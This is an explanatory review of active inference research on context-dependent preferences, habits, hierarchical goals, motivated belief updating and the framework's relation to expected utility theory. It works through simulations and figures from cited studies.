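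Psychologists measure this kind of lag with task switching. A participant sees a letter and a number, and a cue indicates whether to classify the number as odd or even, or the letter as a vowel or consonant. People respond more slowly and make more errors just after the rule changes, especially if the two rules require different keys. Schwöbel and colleagues simulated 50 agents on such a task. The agents draw candidate policies one at a time, check how well each would serve their goals, and stop when they are certain enough. An agent that is unsure of the context therefore takes longer to respond.

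The simulated agents were also slower and less accurate after a switch, because they still gave the previous rule some probability. They could form almost no habits, so habit doesn't explain the effect. When the researchers made the cue less reliable, the agents slowed down much as people do when the cue appears only briefly before the task. Without context in the model, the agents no longer behaved like people. The comparison is qualitative, since Schwöbel and colleagues chose the parameters instead of fitting them to data. Conflicting rules also reduced the agents' accuracy less than they reduce people's.

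### Preferences that depend on the context

Context can also change what an agent wants. Constant, Albarracin and Friston (2025), in *Normative active inference*, model this for a self-driving car that has to obey traffic law. They start with a question from the economic analysis of law, which is how a legal rule affects a rational person's decision. They assume that a person has several sets of preferences and that the context selects among them. For example, someone may prefer ice cream in summer and hot chocolate in winter without changing her mind about either. They argue that a rule doesn't change preferences directly, since a teenager who hears that the drinking age has fallen from 18 to 14 doesn't at once start to prefer alcohol to chocolate. An explanation based on changed beliefs about what an action will lead to is, in their view, too inflexible for cases in which several rules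 might apply.

Constant and colleagues replace the usual single list of preferences with a table that has a row for each outcome and a column for each context. In the notation used earlier, p*(o) becomes p*(o | c), and the expected log preference of a policy becomes

Σ_c q(c) Σ_o q(o | c, π) ln p*(o | c).

If the agent isn't sure of the context, it weights each column by the probability of that context.

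The simulated car starts in the left lane and moves to a point where it has to decide whether to cross into the right lane. It infers two contexts. A solid or dashed line indicates whether the traffic code allows it to change lanes, and a siren indicates whether there is an emergency vehicle behind it. The siren is on with probability 0.875 in an emergency and 0.125 otherwise, and at the start the car gives an emergency a probability of 0.125. If the car crosses a solid line, other drivers honk. The car strongly prefers to avoid honking in every context. It mildly prefers the right lane in normal traffic and prefers it much more strongly in an emergency. The researchers simulated ten decisions under each of seven conditions.

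| Line | Emergency | What the car did | Confidence in its policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solid | No | Moved to the decision point and stayed | Low |
| Solid | Yes | Crossed, despite honking | Rose sharply as it crossed |
| Dashed | No | Crossed | Low |
| Dashed | Yes | Crossed | Rose steadily |
| Solid, then dashed | No | Waited for the dashed line, then crossed | Low |
| Solid, then dashed | Yes | Crossed the solid line early, despite honking | Rose |
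| Solid, then dashed | Begins partway | Crossed the solid line slightly later | Rose after the siren |

The car's aversion to honking is just as strong in an emergency, but its preference for the right lane becomes strong enough to outweigh it. Constant and colleagues also consider the car's low confidence in normal traffic useful, because a car certain of normal traffic would never make way for an ambulance, and one certain of an emergency would always ignore the line. They suggest the car could show its confidence with a coloured light on its roof, so that other drivers at a junction could judge whether it was about to move.

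The simulation is a proof of principle, as Constant and colleagues call it in the paper's subtitle. They set every probability and preference by hand, the car learned nothing, and they did not compare the design with any other. They made the emergency preference strong enough to outweigh the honking, so the car was expected to cross. The simulation shows that one table and one rule of inference can produce all seven behaviours without a separate instruction for each. The researchers propose that a designer could estimate the preferences from how people behave. For example, they say that pedestrians in France tend to ignore a red light when there is no risk, while pedestrians in Germany may obey it rigidly.

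### Habits as expectations about one's own behaviour

The manager may also correct people on the ward simply because she always has. In active inference, a habit is a prior over policies, which means that the agent expects to do what it has done before. In the model of Schwöbel and colleagues, the agent counts how often it has chosen each policy in each context, and the prior follows the counts. The agent then combines its habit with its goals by Bayes' rule:

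p(π | R, c) ∝ p(π | c) p(R | π, c).

Here p(π | c) is the habit, and p(R | π, c) is the probability that the policy leads to the outcomes R that the agent wants.

Suppose both of the manager's policies, speaking up and keeping quiet, start with a count of 1, and that she has spoken up in her last ten conversations on the ward. The counts are now 11 and 1, so her habit gives speaking up a probability of 0.917. Today a colleague is upset, and the manager's goals favour keeping quiet by four to one. The combined odds of speaking up are 11 to 4, so she speaks up with a probability of 0.733. If both counts had started at 1,000, ten conversations would hardly have changed them, and she would speak up with a probability of only 0.202. Her counts for home are separate, so the ward habit has no effect once she is sure she is at home.

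A habit of this kind doesn't need a goal, so it can continue after it stops serving its purpose. *Everything is connected*, a paper on delusions, points out that the count for a policy grows every time the agent performs it, even if the agent doesn't prefer the outcome.

Schwöbel and colleagues measured how habits help and hinder agents in a grid of 20 cells. In each of 200 rounds, an agent had four moves to reach a goal, and after round 100 the goal moved without warning. Fifty agents formed habits quickly and fifty formed almost none. Before the goal moved, the agents with habits chose faster and reached it more often. But in the five rounds after it moved, they reached it only 9.6 per cent of the time, compared with 16.4 per cent for the others. They still gave the old context some probability, so the old habit interfered with their choices.

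Whether habit or deliberation wins depends partly on the precision γ. With a habit included, the softmax rule for choosing a policy becomes

q(π) ∝ p(π | c) exp(−γG(π)).

Suppose the manager's expected free energy is higher for speaking up than for silence by ln 4, or 1.386. With the same habit as before, she speaks up with a probability of 0.917 if the precision γ is 0, 0.733 if it is 1, and 0.407 if it is 2. Above a precision of about 1.73, deliberation outweighs habit and she is more likely to stay silent. When she has a habit, precision can therefore change which policy is most probable, so a context that changes precision can change what she does even if her habits and preferences stay the same.

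An agent's choice also depends on how much time it has. The agents of Schwöbel and colleagues draw candidate policies from their habits and only then check them against their goals, so a hurried choice is more likely to be habitual. The researchers applied this idea to the Eriksen flanker task, in which a person presses one of two keys in response to the symbol in the middle of a row and tries to ignore the symbols on either side. When the outer symbols call for the other key, people's fastest responses are wrong more often than they would be by chance. The simulated agents, which had a habit of responding to the outer symbols, made the same early errors. The pattern of errors changed drastically when the researchers removed the habit, stopped it from updating during the experiment or unlinked it from the context.

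Researchers have disagreed about what a habit should contain. *Active inference and learning* models it as a fixed mapping from one state to the next, which is the same in every context. *Caching mechanisms for habit formation in Active Inference* explores agents that reuse stored results instead of planning. It finds that this works only if, among other conditions, the agent's preferences stay fixed and it knows how its actions change the world. An agent with context-dependent preferences would therefore need to store a separate habit for each context. *Active Inference, homeostatic regulation and adaptive behavioural control* adds a reason to have habits. If pressing a lever reliably brings food, an animal should keep pressing it unless it expects to gain more than it loses by searching for something better.

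According to *Meta-control of the exploration-exploitation dilemma emerges from probabilistic inference*, an agent can learn default behaviour for each context, and some maladaptive habits may come from inferring the wrong context. If the manager corrects her brother as though he were a junior colleague, her habit may work well on the ward, but she may be mistaken about where it applies. She would then need a clearer cue about the context, rather than practice at keeping quiet.

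### Goals from a higher level

The manager's goal in a single conversation depends on facts that change more slowly, such as whether she is on duty and whether the ward is short of staff. Pezzulo, Rigoli and Friston (2018), in *Hierarchical Active Inference*, represent such facts at higher levels of the model. Each level gives the level below it a starting point and a set of preferences. They also separate the context for control, which determines what an action leads to, from the context for motivation, which determines how desirable the outcomes are. Their example is a diner deciding whether to have dessert.

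| Level | Context for control | Context for motivation |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate situation | Food within reach invites the diner to take it | Low blood sugar makes dessert more attractive |
| General rules | In a restaurant, guests ask a waiter | The diner is on a diet |
| Particular occasion | Today is buffet day | Today is the diner's birthday |

The two kinds of context can change independently. The diner may lose her appetite without changing her mind about how to get dessert, or discover the buffet without becoming hungrier. Goals at different levels can also conflict, as the diet and the birthday do. In the proposed model, the motivational side sets the precision of the goals that each level passes down, and the goal with the higher precision has more influence on what the diner does. Pezzulo and colleagues associate control with regions towards the top and side of the frontal lobe,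 and motivation with regions lower down and nearer the middle. In their simulated game, a player can take a low offer or wait for a higher one that may never come. The simulation has only one level, so it illustrates self-restraint but doesn't test the hierarchy.

A higher level could also narrow what an agent thinks about. *Contextualizing predictive minds*, a review article, divides memory into concepts, events and contexts, and proposes that contexts focus planning on the task at hand. This would help with the frame problem, the difficulty of picking out the few relevant facts from everything an agent knows. *Building a robotic self* similarly claims that people do not plan within a complete representation of their surroundings, and encode only what seems relevant to their behaviour. In TUHH's talk announcement *Contextualizing Predictive Minds and Machines* (2025), Martin Butz of the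 University of Tübingen describes the benefit as deeper planning with less mental effort. On this view, the family history of the manager on the ward never enters her planning, which leaves fewer policies to score.

### Reactive, sentient and intentional behaviour

A higher level can pass down a goal as an observation to prefer or as a hidden state to reach. Friston, Salvatori and colleagues (2023), in *Active Inference and Intentional Behaviour*, base a division of behaviour into three kinds partly on this difference:

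- Reactive behaviour responds to the present without predicting what the response will lead to. A thermostat behaves this way, and so does a reinforcement learning agent that looks up the best action for each state in a table.
- Sentient behaviour depends on predictions of what the agent would observe after each action. The agent chooses with probabilities σ(−G), where σ is the softmax function.
- Intentional behaviour aims at a particular hidden state, possibly many steps away. The agent chooses with probabilities σ(−G − H), where H is a penalty for moves that would take it off every path to that state.

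Friston and colleagues define "sentient" by the kind of planning an organism does, and suggest that insects might be sentient in this sense and that mammals might be intentional. They leave open whether their approach can explain felt experience. Some researchers objected when a 2022 paper applied the word "sentient" to neurons in a dish that had learned to play the video game Pong.

To calculate H, the agent works backwards from the intended state. It finds every state from which it could get there in one move, then in two, and so on until it reaches its present state. It then penalises any next move that would put the intended state out of reach in the remaining number of moves. This takes little computation because the agent only has to know which moves are possible and doesn't need to compare the value of every sequence.

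The simulations compare agents with and without an intended state. In the experiment with neurons, the researchers had sent unpredictable noise to the cells whenever they missed the ball. The simulated player without an intended state received similar noise and no reward. It learned that a miss made its observations unpredictable, and since expected free energy penalises ambiguity, it began to avoid misses. It returned the ball up to seven times in a row on a small court, but at most four times on a wider and shallower one. An agent whose intended state was hitting the ball played fluently on the harder court after about three minutes of simulated time.

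The other main test was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves balls between towers to reach a target arrangement. Two agents that planned only one move ahead attempted the same 100 problems. The agent that preferred observations resembling the target failed every problem that needed five or more moves. The agent with the target as its intended state solved all 100, including those that needed eight or more.

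Working backwards from a goal is useful, but it doesn't distinguish active inference from theories based on utility. Friston and colleagues say that reinforcement learning can't explain sentient or intentional behaviour. However, they mainly contrast active inference with agents that don't plan, and many reinforcement learning agents plan using a model of the world. The backward calculation resembles dynamic programming, a standard way of maximising reward. A planner that receives a reward at the target and a small penalty for each move will also look for the shortest route.

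The intended state can depend on context. If a higher level infers the context, the agent could learn which state to aim for in each context, and planning would become habitual. Friston and colleagues leave this for later work.

### One abstract structure in many places

In *Schema-based active inference supports rapid generalization of experience*, Van de Maele, Verbelen and colleagues (2026) give an agent a higher level that sets intended states for a lower one. A schema is an abstract structure that many experiences share. For example, a nurse who moves to another hospital may already know the order of events in a shift handover and only need to learn where each one takes place.

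The task comes from an experiment with rodents. A maze has nine wells in a three-by-three grid, and four of them, A, B, C and D, provide a reward if the animal visits them in order, after which the cycle starts again. The four rewarded wells move in each new block of trials, but the cycle stays the same. An animal that has understood the cycle can go straight to A after it finds D, even if it has completed the circuit only once.

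The lower level of the simulated agent contains a map of the maze's 105 locations, which the agent learns before the task begins. The higher level learns the cycle. A table called the grounding likelihood links the two levels by giving the probability of each location for each abstract goal. The agent learns this table by counting. When it finds a reward, it adds 1 to the count for that location. When it expects a reward and finds none, it adds a total of 0.05, spread over the counts for all the other locations. To act, the agent works out the next goal at the higher level, uses the table to convert that goal into a location, and plans a route there at the lower level using the penalty H.

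Van de Maele and colleagues ran their agents on 40 blocks of 10,000 steps each. One agent learned the cycle from random movement in the first block alone, and came close to the best possible performance on the 39 blocks it had not seen. Another learned the cycle during the task and also came close. The comparison agents had the same two levels and map but had to learn each arrangement of rewards separately. After training on 20 of the 40 arrangements, such an agent generalised poorly to the rest. After training on all 40, it matched the average performance of the agents with a schema but never mastered 3 of the blocks, plausibly because it confused similar arrangements.

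A harder version of the task places two of the four goals at the same well, so the order is A, B, C, B. After a reward at B, the agent has to remember whether it got there from A or C. Agents with a single state for B struggled, while those with two learned the task and came close to the best possible score. The ward manager similarly needs separate states for the same remark from the same person if the response should depend on what came before it.

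In a further version, the agent keeps several tables and treats the choice between them as a hidden context that it infers. If no table explains its observations well enough, it creates a new one. When Van de Maele and colleagues let arrangements recur, this agent learned faster than one that started a fresh table for every block, because it could recognise an arrangement and reuse what it had learned. The two agents learned at a similar rate when no arrangement recurred.

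The gain comes from separating the order of the goals from their locations. The agents without a schema also used active inference, so the study supports this structure but doesn't test active inference against other theories. Van de Maele and colleagues note that several other kinds of model, including neural networks that learn how to learn, can also apply an old structure to new material, and they leave open which approach works best.

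They also compared the agent's internal quantities with recordings from the medial frontal cortex of rodents doing the same task. Many cells there respond to the animal's progress towards its next goal, regardless of which goal it is or how far away it is. In the model, a measure based on H rises similarly as the agent approaches any goal, though it tracks physical distance more directly than the cells do. Other cells change which goal they respond to when the rewards move, but groups of them keep the same order relative to a particular place. The table that links goals to locations reproduces this pattern.

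The match is qualitative and incomplete. The higher level of the model has states that represent the same abstract goal in every block, but the rodent recordings contained no cells that did so, although researchers have found such cells in monkeys. A stronger test would be to disrupt particular groups of cells. The model predicts that disrupting the cells that link goals to places would make it harder for the animal to learn a new arrangement, while disrupting the cells that track the stage of the task would make it choose the wrong next goal.

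### Comparison with a utility function over outcomes and contexts

A utility function can reproduce the context-dependent preferences of the simulated car if it covers pairs of outcome and context. Friston and colleagues defined utility as log preference in 2017, so a modeller can set u(o, c) = ln p*(o | c) and give this function to an expected utility maximiser. Suppose that honking costs 4, and that reaching the right lane is worth 1 in normal traffic and 6 in an emergency. If the car gives an emergency a probability of e, then crossing a solid line is worth

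(1 − e) × 1 + e × 6 − 4 = 5e − 3.

If staying is worth 0, the car should cross when e is above 0.6. Hearing the simulation's siren once raises e from 0.125 to 0.5, and hearing it again raises e to 0.875 if the two observations are independent. The utility maximiser therefore stays after the first observation and crosses after the second. Its behaviour resembles the simulated car's, though the calculation doesn't involve free energy.

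A utility maximiser in a POMDP updates its belief about the context by the same rule as an active inference agent, but the two value information differently. An experimenter could test for this difference by offering people information about a context that has no bearing on their choice, because only an active inference agent would give up something to get it.

In one respect, a table of conditional preferences is less expressive than a utility function. The probabilities in each column add up to 1, so they represent what the agent prefers within a context but not which context it prefers to be in. This doesn't matter for the simulated car, which can't influence the context. But suppose it could, and it gave being in the right lane a probability of 0.6 in normal traffic and 0.95 in an emergency. The log preference for that lane would be −0.511 in normal traffic and −0.051 in an emergency,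 so the car would have a reason to cause an emergency. To prevent this, a modeller using a utility function can lower every value in the emergency column by the same amount, whereas one using active inference has to add a separate preference about the context itself, or about something that reveals it.

Habits are a clearer example of what active inference adds to utility theory. A utility function over outcomes and contexts ranks policies only by what they lead to, so familiarity alone does not raise a policy's rank. The agents that kept taking the old route after the goal had moved did worse by their own preferences. A theorist could count repetition as an outcome and assign it a utility, but that utility would only restate the habit. A modeller could also add a count of past choices to a utility maximiser, but active inference already includes such a count and combines it with goals by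 Bayes' rule.

The framework also offers an account of learning, whereas expected utility theory takes the utility function as given. But so far, the agents in these studies have learned habits and facts more than desires. The agents of Schwöbel and colleagues learned what to expect and what to repeat in each context, but the outcomes they wanted were fixed. The agents with a schema came closer to learning desires, because they learned which location to aim for in each arrangement, though the researchers had built in the pursuit of reward. Constant and colleagues wrote their table of preferences by hand. An agent that learned such a table from experience would be better evidence that active inference can explain how people come to want different things in different situations. Shard theory explains this by separate values that each situation activates.

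## How the framework describes beliefs that resist evidence

People's beliefs, like their actions and desires, depend on the situation. The ward manager may accept a criticism at work but reject the same criticism at her brother's table. Active inference explains such differences mainly by the precision of her beliefs and of the evidence. In a recent extension, people may also prefer to hold some beliefs over others.

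### Confident and weak beliefs

Suppose the manager rates how careful people are with money on a scale from 0 to 100. She puts both her brother and a new colleague at 30. Her belief about her brother has a precision of 19, after years of watching him, and her belief about the colleague has a precision of 1. Each of them then shows her a tidy set of accounts that suggests a score of 70, with a precision of 1. By the rule used earlier for the thermometer, her new estimates are

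colleague: 30 + [1 / (1 + 1)] × (70 − 30) = 50

brother: 30 + [1 / (19 + 1)] × (70 − 30) = 32.

Her brother would need 19 such sets of accounts to reach 50. Her stubbornness follows from Bayes' rule and is reasonable if her confidence rests on that much earlier evidence. A prior can be so precise that no evidence changes it, and the framework treats some goals as priors of this kind.

The setting can also change how much weight she gives the evidence. Suppose her belief about her brother had a precision of only 4. If she reads his accounts at her desk and gives them a precision of 4, her estimate rises to 50. If he shows her the same accounts during a family quarrel and she gives them a precision of 0.2, it rises only to 31.9.

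Prior beliefs also affect what people see. Many people see only scattered black and white patches in a photograph by Ronald C. James until someone suggests that it contains a Dalmatian. Then they see the dog. In terms of predictive coding, the higher levels of the visual system now predict a head, legs and a back in particular places, and these predictions account for patches that were previously unexplained.

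A calculation shows how a suggestion could have such a large effect. Suppose the patches are 50 times as likely if there is a dog in the picture as if there isn't. A viewer who gives a dog a prior probability of 0.001 ends up with a probability of 0.048 after seeing the patches. A viewer who has heard the suggestion and starts at 0.5 ends up at 0.98.

Psychologists study the effect with similar two-tone pictures made from ordinary photographs. *Neural dynamics of visual ambiguity resolution by perceptual prior* describes how people often fail to recognise such a picture even after several looks, but recognise it effortlessly once they have seen the original. The effect can last for months or a lifetime. In *Effects of meaningfulness on perception*, which used 71 pictures, the share of viewers who could name the object without a cue ranged from none to 95 per cent, depending on the picture.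 These results confirm that prior knowledge changes perception, but other theories of vision could explain them too.

### Precision in different settings

In *A Bayesian computational model reveals a failure to adapt interoceptive precision estimates*, Smith, Kuplicki and colleagues (2020) asked 434 people to tap a key whenever they felt their heart beat. They fitted a simplified active inference model to each person's taps, estimating the prior probability of feeling a heartbeat separately from the precision of the signal from the heart. Precision ranges from 0, when the taps are unrelated to the heartbeats, to 0.5.

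When the researchers told people not to guess, the average prior among the 52 healthy participants fell from 0.44 to 0.15, while their precision stayed at 0.04. When participants also held their breath, which makes the heartbeat easier to feel, the healthy group's precision rose to 0.07. It remained at 0.03 or 0.04 in the groups with depression, anxiety, eating disorders or substance use disorders. The researchers found no strong evidence that patients' priors differed from those of healthy participants. They later replicated the difference in precision in a preregistered study of 285 people.

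So an instruction changed what healthy people expected, and a change in the body altered how closely their beliefs followed the evidence. But the fitted precision measures only how well taps track heartbeats, so it would rise whether the signal became stronger or the brain gave more weight to the same signal. The result also does not hold for every bodily signal. *Gastrointestinal Interoception and Relapse in Anorexia Nervosa* used vibrations in the gut and found that precision rose more in patients than in healthy people when the stimulation became stronger.

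Some theorists propose that people with depression hold negative beliefs about themselves with too much precision, so good news hardly changes those beliefs. Feldmann, Kube and colleagues (2022), in *Testing Bayesian models of belief updating in the context of depressive symptomatology*, tested this in a non-clinical sample of 133 people. In each of 12 rounds, participants predicted how many of 20 questions about facial expressions they would get right and indicated how sure they were. They then received invented feedback and made a new prediction. The first prediction and its stated certainty gave the researchers each person's prior and its precision, so they could calculate the correct Bayesian response to the feedback.

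People with more depressive symptoms revised their predictions more negatively than Bayes' rule required, though a few cases influenced this result. The researchers found no evidence that these participants' priors were too precise. Most participants had mild symptoms at worst, and the task may have mattered too little to them to provoke a strong bias, so the theory could still hold for patients.

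Precision may also depend on whether news is good or bad. In a common test, people estimate their risk of misfortunes such as cancer, learn the actual risk, and estimate again. They tend to revise more when the news is good. *An Active Inference Model of the Optimism Bias* (Fisher, Whyte and Hohwy, 2025) explains this with a hidden context that is either optimistic or pessimistic. In the optimistic context, the agent treats good news as more reliable than bad news, and in the pessimistic context it does the reverse.

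The simulated agents learned which context they were in from 260 good or bad events, which represented weekly experiences over the first five years of childhood. Agents with more bad experiences generally became more pessimistic. An agent that had come to give the optimistic context a probability of 0.9 then revised its beliefs much as 14 healthy people had in an earlier experiment, while an agent that gave it a probability of 0.5 resembled 15 patients with major depression. The researchers had searched for the precision values that best reproduced such findings, so the resemblance is not an independent prediction.

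In a gambling task, the most pessimistic agent tried both options a few times and then refused to play, so it no longer received evidence that might have changed its belief. A belief can also persist this way, without the agent having to discount contrary evidence.

The bias towards good news changes with the setting. Garrett, González-Garzón and colleagues (2018), in *Updating Beliefs under Perceived Threat*, found that it disappeared when people felt threatened, both in the laboratory and among firefighters on duty. One could model this as a shift towards the pessimistic context, though the simulations by Fisher and colleagues don't include it.

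Critics argue that optimistic update bias is partly an artefact of how researchers measure it. They also reported that people revised their beliefs more after bad news when the events were pleasant, which is the opposite pattern. *Optimistic update bias holds firm* attributes that reversal to flaws in the critics' method and reports that the bias survives three tests the critics proposed. The bias may still be small. In *Optimistic bias in updating beliefs about climate change*, a study of 604 people, 47.2 per cent revised more after good news and 32.7 per cent more after bad news, and the average difference in revision was only 0.16 standard deviations.

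### The cost of changing one's mind

In the models described so far, an agent changes its mind as far as its prior and the evidence warrant, even if it misjudges how reliable the evidence is. *On the Variational Costs of Changing Our Minds* (Hyland and Albarracin, 2025) argues that people also weigh what it would cost them to hold a different belief, and treats resistance to evidence as an adaptive response to these costs.

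Beliefs resist evidence partly because revising them takes mental effort and energy, and a rapid revision should waste more energy than a gradual one. Hyland and Albarracin cite a result from thermodynamics in which the minimum waste is L²/2K, where L is the length of the path between two states of belief and K is the number of steps, so doubling the number of steps halves the minimum. They acknowledge that nobody knows how much this matters in the brain.

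A belief can also be a sign of membership in a group, so a person who gives it up may lose friends or status. In a study that Hyland and Albarracin cite, American partisans overestimated the backlash they would get from their own side for voicing dissent by about 0.87 standard deviations. They worried less after thinking about their past loyalty to the group.

However, this study measured the penalty people expected for speaking, and a person who changes her mind can avoid that penalty by keeping quiet. To explain why a belief persists in private, a theorist has to add that people absorb the group's expectations or find the new belief unpleasant in itself. Hyland and Albarracin suggest both.

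Their model gives the agent preferences over its own beliefs as well as over what it observes, which some critics would regard as confusing wanting with believing. Given an observation o, the agent chooses the belief q that maximises

V(q) = U(q, o) + α E_q[ln p(o | s)] − λ D_KL[q(s) ‖ p(s)].

U is the affective utility of a belief, or how good it is to hold. The other two terms subtract the belief's inaccuracy and complexity, the two parts of variational free energy. The weight α sets how much the agent cares about explaining the observation, and λ sets how strongly moving away from the prior p(s) is penalised. If U is the same for every belief and α and λ are both 1, then V is minus the variational free energy, up to a constant, and the agent follows Bayes' rule. As λ approaches 0, the agent believes whatever maximises the first two terms, regardless of its prior, and as λ grows very large,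 it stops changing its beliefs.

If U gives each state s a fixed value c_s, weighted by how strongly the agent believes in that state, the best belief is

q(s) ∝ p(s) × p(o | s)^(α/λ) × exp(c_s/λ).

The preference therefore works like an additional piece of evidence. Suppose the manager believes with probability 0.8 that her brother is reliable, which is odds of 4 to 1. She then finds an unpaid bill that is four times as likely if he is unreliable. By Bayes' rule, her probability falls to 0.5. With λ at 2 and α at 1, it falls only to 0.67. If λ is 1 but believing him reliable is worth ln 4, or 1.386, more to her than believing him unreliable, the preference cancels the effect of the bill and her probability stays at 0.8.

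Hyland and Albarracin do not make the preference depend on context, but a modeller could, using a table like the one for the self-driving car. At the family dinner table, where thinking badly of her brother is painful, the bill would leave the manager's belief unchanged. At the bank, where she has no such preference, it would bring her belief to 0.5.

The formula also supports their advice to change people's minds gradually. When λ is 1, it gives a penalty of 0.368 for moving from a probability of 0.5 to 0.9 in one step. If the person moves to 0.7 first and fully adopts that belief before moving to 0.9, the penalties are 0.082 and 0.116, which total 0.199 when added before rounding.

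### What the simulations reproduce

Hyland and Albarracin ran three sets of simulations in which an agent judged which of two states was true. In the first, the agent started with a prior probability of 0.3 for the state it preferred to believe in, and received evidence of varying strength. A higher λ kept its belief closer to the prior. A higher α made its belief depend more on the evidence and less on what it wanted to believe.

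The second set concerned confirmation bias, the tendency to seek or favour evidence for what one already believes. The agent chose between evidence that supported its preferred belief and evidence against it. When the supporting evidence also required the smaller change in belief, the agent always chose it. When the supporting evidence required the larger change, the agent chose it at low values of λ but chose the opposing evidence once λ exceeded a threshold. The agent's choice in effect depended on what each piece of evidence would show, which someone choosing a newspaper can only guess.

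In the third set, two agents had the same prior and saw the same evidence but preferred opposite beliefs. Their final beliefs were far apart when λ or α was low and closer together when either was high. For example, if both start at 0.5, the evidence is neutral, and each gains 1 from certainty in its preferred state, they end at 0.88 and 0.12 when λ is 0.5, but at 0.55 and 0.45 when λ is 5.

The simulations reproduce the general form of confirmation bias and polarisation, but Hyland and Albarracin didn't fit them to data. For any final belief short of certainty, a modeller can find values of c_s that produce it, so the model explains a stubborn belief only if the modeller measures the preference independently. The model covers a single revision and leaves out how beliefs develop over time and spread through groups.

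An agent can show confirmation bias without preferring some beliefs to others. *The adaptive nature of confirmation bias* (2026) derives the bias for an agent that chooses the most informative evidence. The derivation replaces ordinary probability with the mathematics of quantum theory, in which different possible observations need not have a joint probability. Under that assumption, the most informative choice also gives the lowest chance of error, and it favours the hypothesis that the agent already thinks more likely. The derivation doesn't establish that human beliefs follow this mathematics, but people's preference for evidence that supports what they already believe is, on its own, only weak evidence that they prefer to hold certain beliefs.

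### Believing, preferring to believe and professing

The manager might also privately accept that her brother is unreliable and still defend him at dinner because her family rewards her for it. Expected utility theory can easily describe this by giving her accurate beliefs and a utility for saying certain things.

The table compares these possibilities when the manager starts at 0.8. Evidence for or against her brother has odds of 4 to 1, and neutral evidence is equally likely whether or not he is reliable.

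| Account | Evidence against | Neutral evidence | Evidence for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bayesian updating | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| High cost of revision (λ = 2) | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Preference for believing him reliable | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Accurate belief, but a reward for praising him | 0.50 in private | 0.80 in private | 0.94 in private |

The neutral evidence is the most useful because she learns nothing from it, so only a preference over beliefs can change her private belief. With other evidence, an observer who didn't know her prior could mistake a preference for a confident prior.

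*The Fake News Effect* (Thaler, 2020) reports an experiment using neutral evidence. About 1,000 Americans answered factual questions on nine political topics, such as the murder rate at the end of Barack Obama's presidency. For each question, they gave a number that they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. They were then told that the true answer was higher or lower than their number, and judged whether the message came from a source that always told the truth or one that always lied. Because they thought both directions were equally likely, a Bayesian would have no reason to trust or distrust the source of either message. A large penalty for revising beliefs wouldn't lead them to trust one message more than the other either.

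On average, people rated messages that favoured their party as 9 percentage points more likely to be true than messages that favoured the other party. The difference was significant for eight of the nine topics, and Thaler replicated the main results a year later. Participants also tended to revise their original answers away from the average answer, so opinions became more polarised even though the messages contained no information.

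Thaler's formula for motivated reasoning adds a motive to the prior and the evidence, just as Hyland and Albarracin's solution does. If the answers centre on 50 per cent, a favourable message had the same effect as evidence with odds of about 1.2 to 1. This effect is much weaker than the manager's preference in the example, but ten in a row would amount to odds of about 6 to 1 if they accumulate.

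The experiment is evidence against ordinary Bayesian updating, but it fits more than one alternative. An agent like the one in the optimism model, which treats welcome news as more reliable, would also trust favourable messages more. *Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning* (2020) found no effect of good news in itself, but a bias of 5.3 percentage points for news about people's politics or themselves. This result fits better with the idea that people protect beliefs tied to their group or self-image than with the idea that they believe whatever is pleasant.

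Professing is harder to rule out. Participants answered online without an audience, so they had little social reason to pretend, and they earned more on average for honest answers. But the penalty for slightly misreporting a belief was small. Someone who thought a message was equally likely to be true or false but reported 60 per cent lost an expected 1 point out of 100. A person could accept that loss for the satisfaction of supporting her party.

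Higher stakes would help separate the two explanations. If people are only professing, the gap should shrink towards zero as dishonest answers cost them more money. If they have come to believe what they prefer, they should keep giving the same answers and lose the money. Private actions provide a similar test outside the laboratory. If the manager praises her brother at dinner but secretly sets money aside to cover his debts, she probably doesn't believe what she tells her family.

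## What expected utility theory already covers

Expected utility theory can describe a manager who says one thing at dinner and does another in private. Many proponents of active inference nevertheless regard utility theory as a special case of their own theory. In *Addressing the Subsumption Thesis*, Kuhn (2025) names this claim the subsumption thesis and replies that utility theory already explains much of the behaviour that proponents credit to active inference.

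### Deriving expected utility from expected free energy

Sajid, Da Costa and colleagues (2021), in *Active inference, Bayesian optimal design, and expected utility*, give the basic derivation. They start from expected free energy in its second form:

G(π) = −(information gain) − E_q(o | π)[ln p*(o)].

If the utility u(o) of an outcome is its log preference, and one drops information gain, this leaves

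G(π) = −E_q(o | π)[u(o)].

If a modeller drops the information gain, the policy with the lowest score is the one with the highest expected utility. Conversely, for any finite set of outcomes, a modeller can turn a utility function into a preference by making p*(o) proportional to exp(u(o)). If the modeller drops the preferences instead of the information gain, the agent chooses policies as a statistician would choose the most informative experiment. Sajid and colleagues conclude that active inference combines expected utility theory and the theory of experimental design in one quantity.

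Da Costa and colleagues made the stronger claim in 2024 that active inference "englobes the principles of expected utility theory", and that one could in theory rewrite any reinforcement learning algorithm that meets its assumptions as an active inference algorithm. Friston and colleagues repeated in 2026 that active inference subsumes expected utility maximisation and also explains exploration.

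Deleting a term from active inference's formula to get expected utility produces a different theory, so the derivation alone doesn't show that active inference contains utility theory. Expected utility is a special case only where the deleted term doesn't affect the choice, which happens when every option is equally informative. But most choices are between options that differ in how much they reveal, and utility theory applies to those too. To contain utility theory, active inference has to reproduce a utility maximiser's choices in those cases as well.

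### The reward-maximisation theorem

Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, prove a result of this kind. They give each state s a reward R(s) and build the agent's preference from it:

p*(s) ∝ exp(βR(s)).

β sets how sharp the preference is. Raising it increases every difference in log preference, while the rest of the score stays within fixed limits. As β approaches infinity, the action sequences with the lowest expected free energy therefore all maximise expected reward. In the earlier example of the hungry animal, if food is worth 1 and no food is worth 0, β equals the gap in log preference, and the animal switches to the option with the higher chance of food once β exceeds 3.466. For any finite list of action sequences, some finite β is enough, but it has to be larger when the best sequences are closer in expected reward.

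The preference must become sharper without becoming absolute. If the animal gave food a probability of exactly 1, any plan with some chance of no food would have an infinite score, and the animal could not rank a 70 per cent chance of food above a 50 per cent chance. Sajid and colleagues overlook this when they say that active inference reduces to expected utility if the agent's preference is concentrated on a single point.

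The theorem also requires that the problem have finitely many states and steps, that the agent know the rewards and the probability that each action leads to each state, and that its inferences about hidden states be exact. Da Costa and colleagues note that with approximate inference, the result holds only to the extent that the approximation is accurate.

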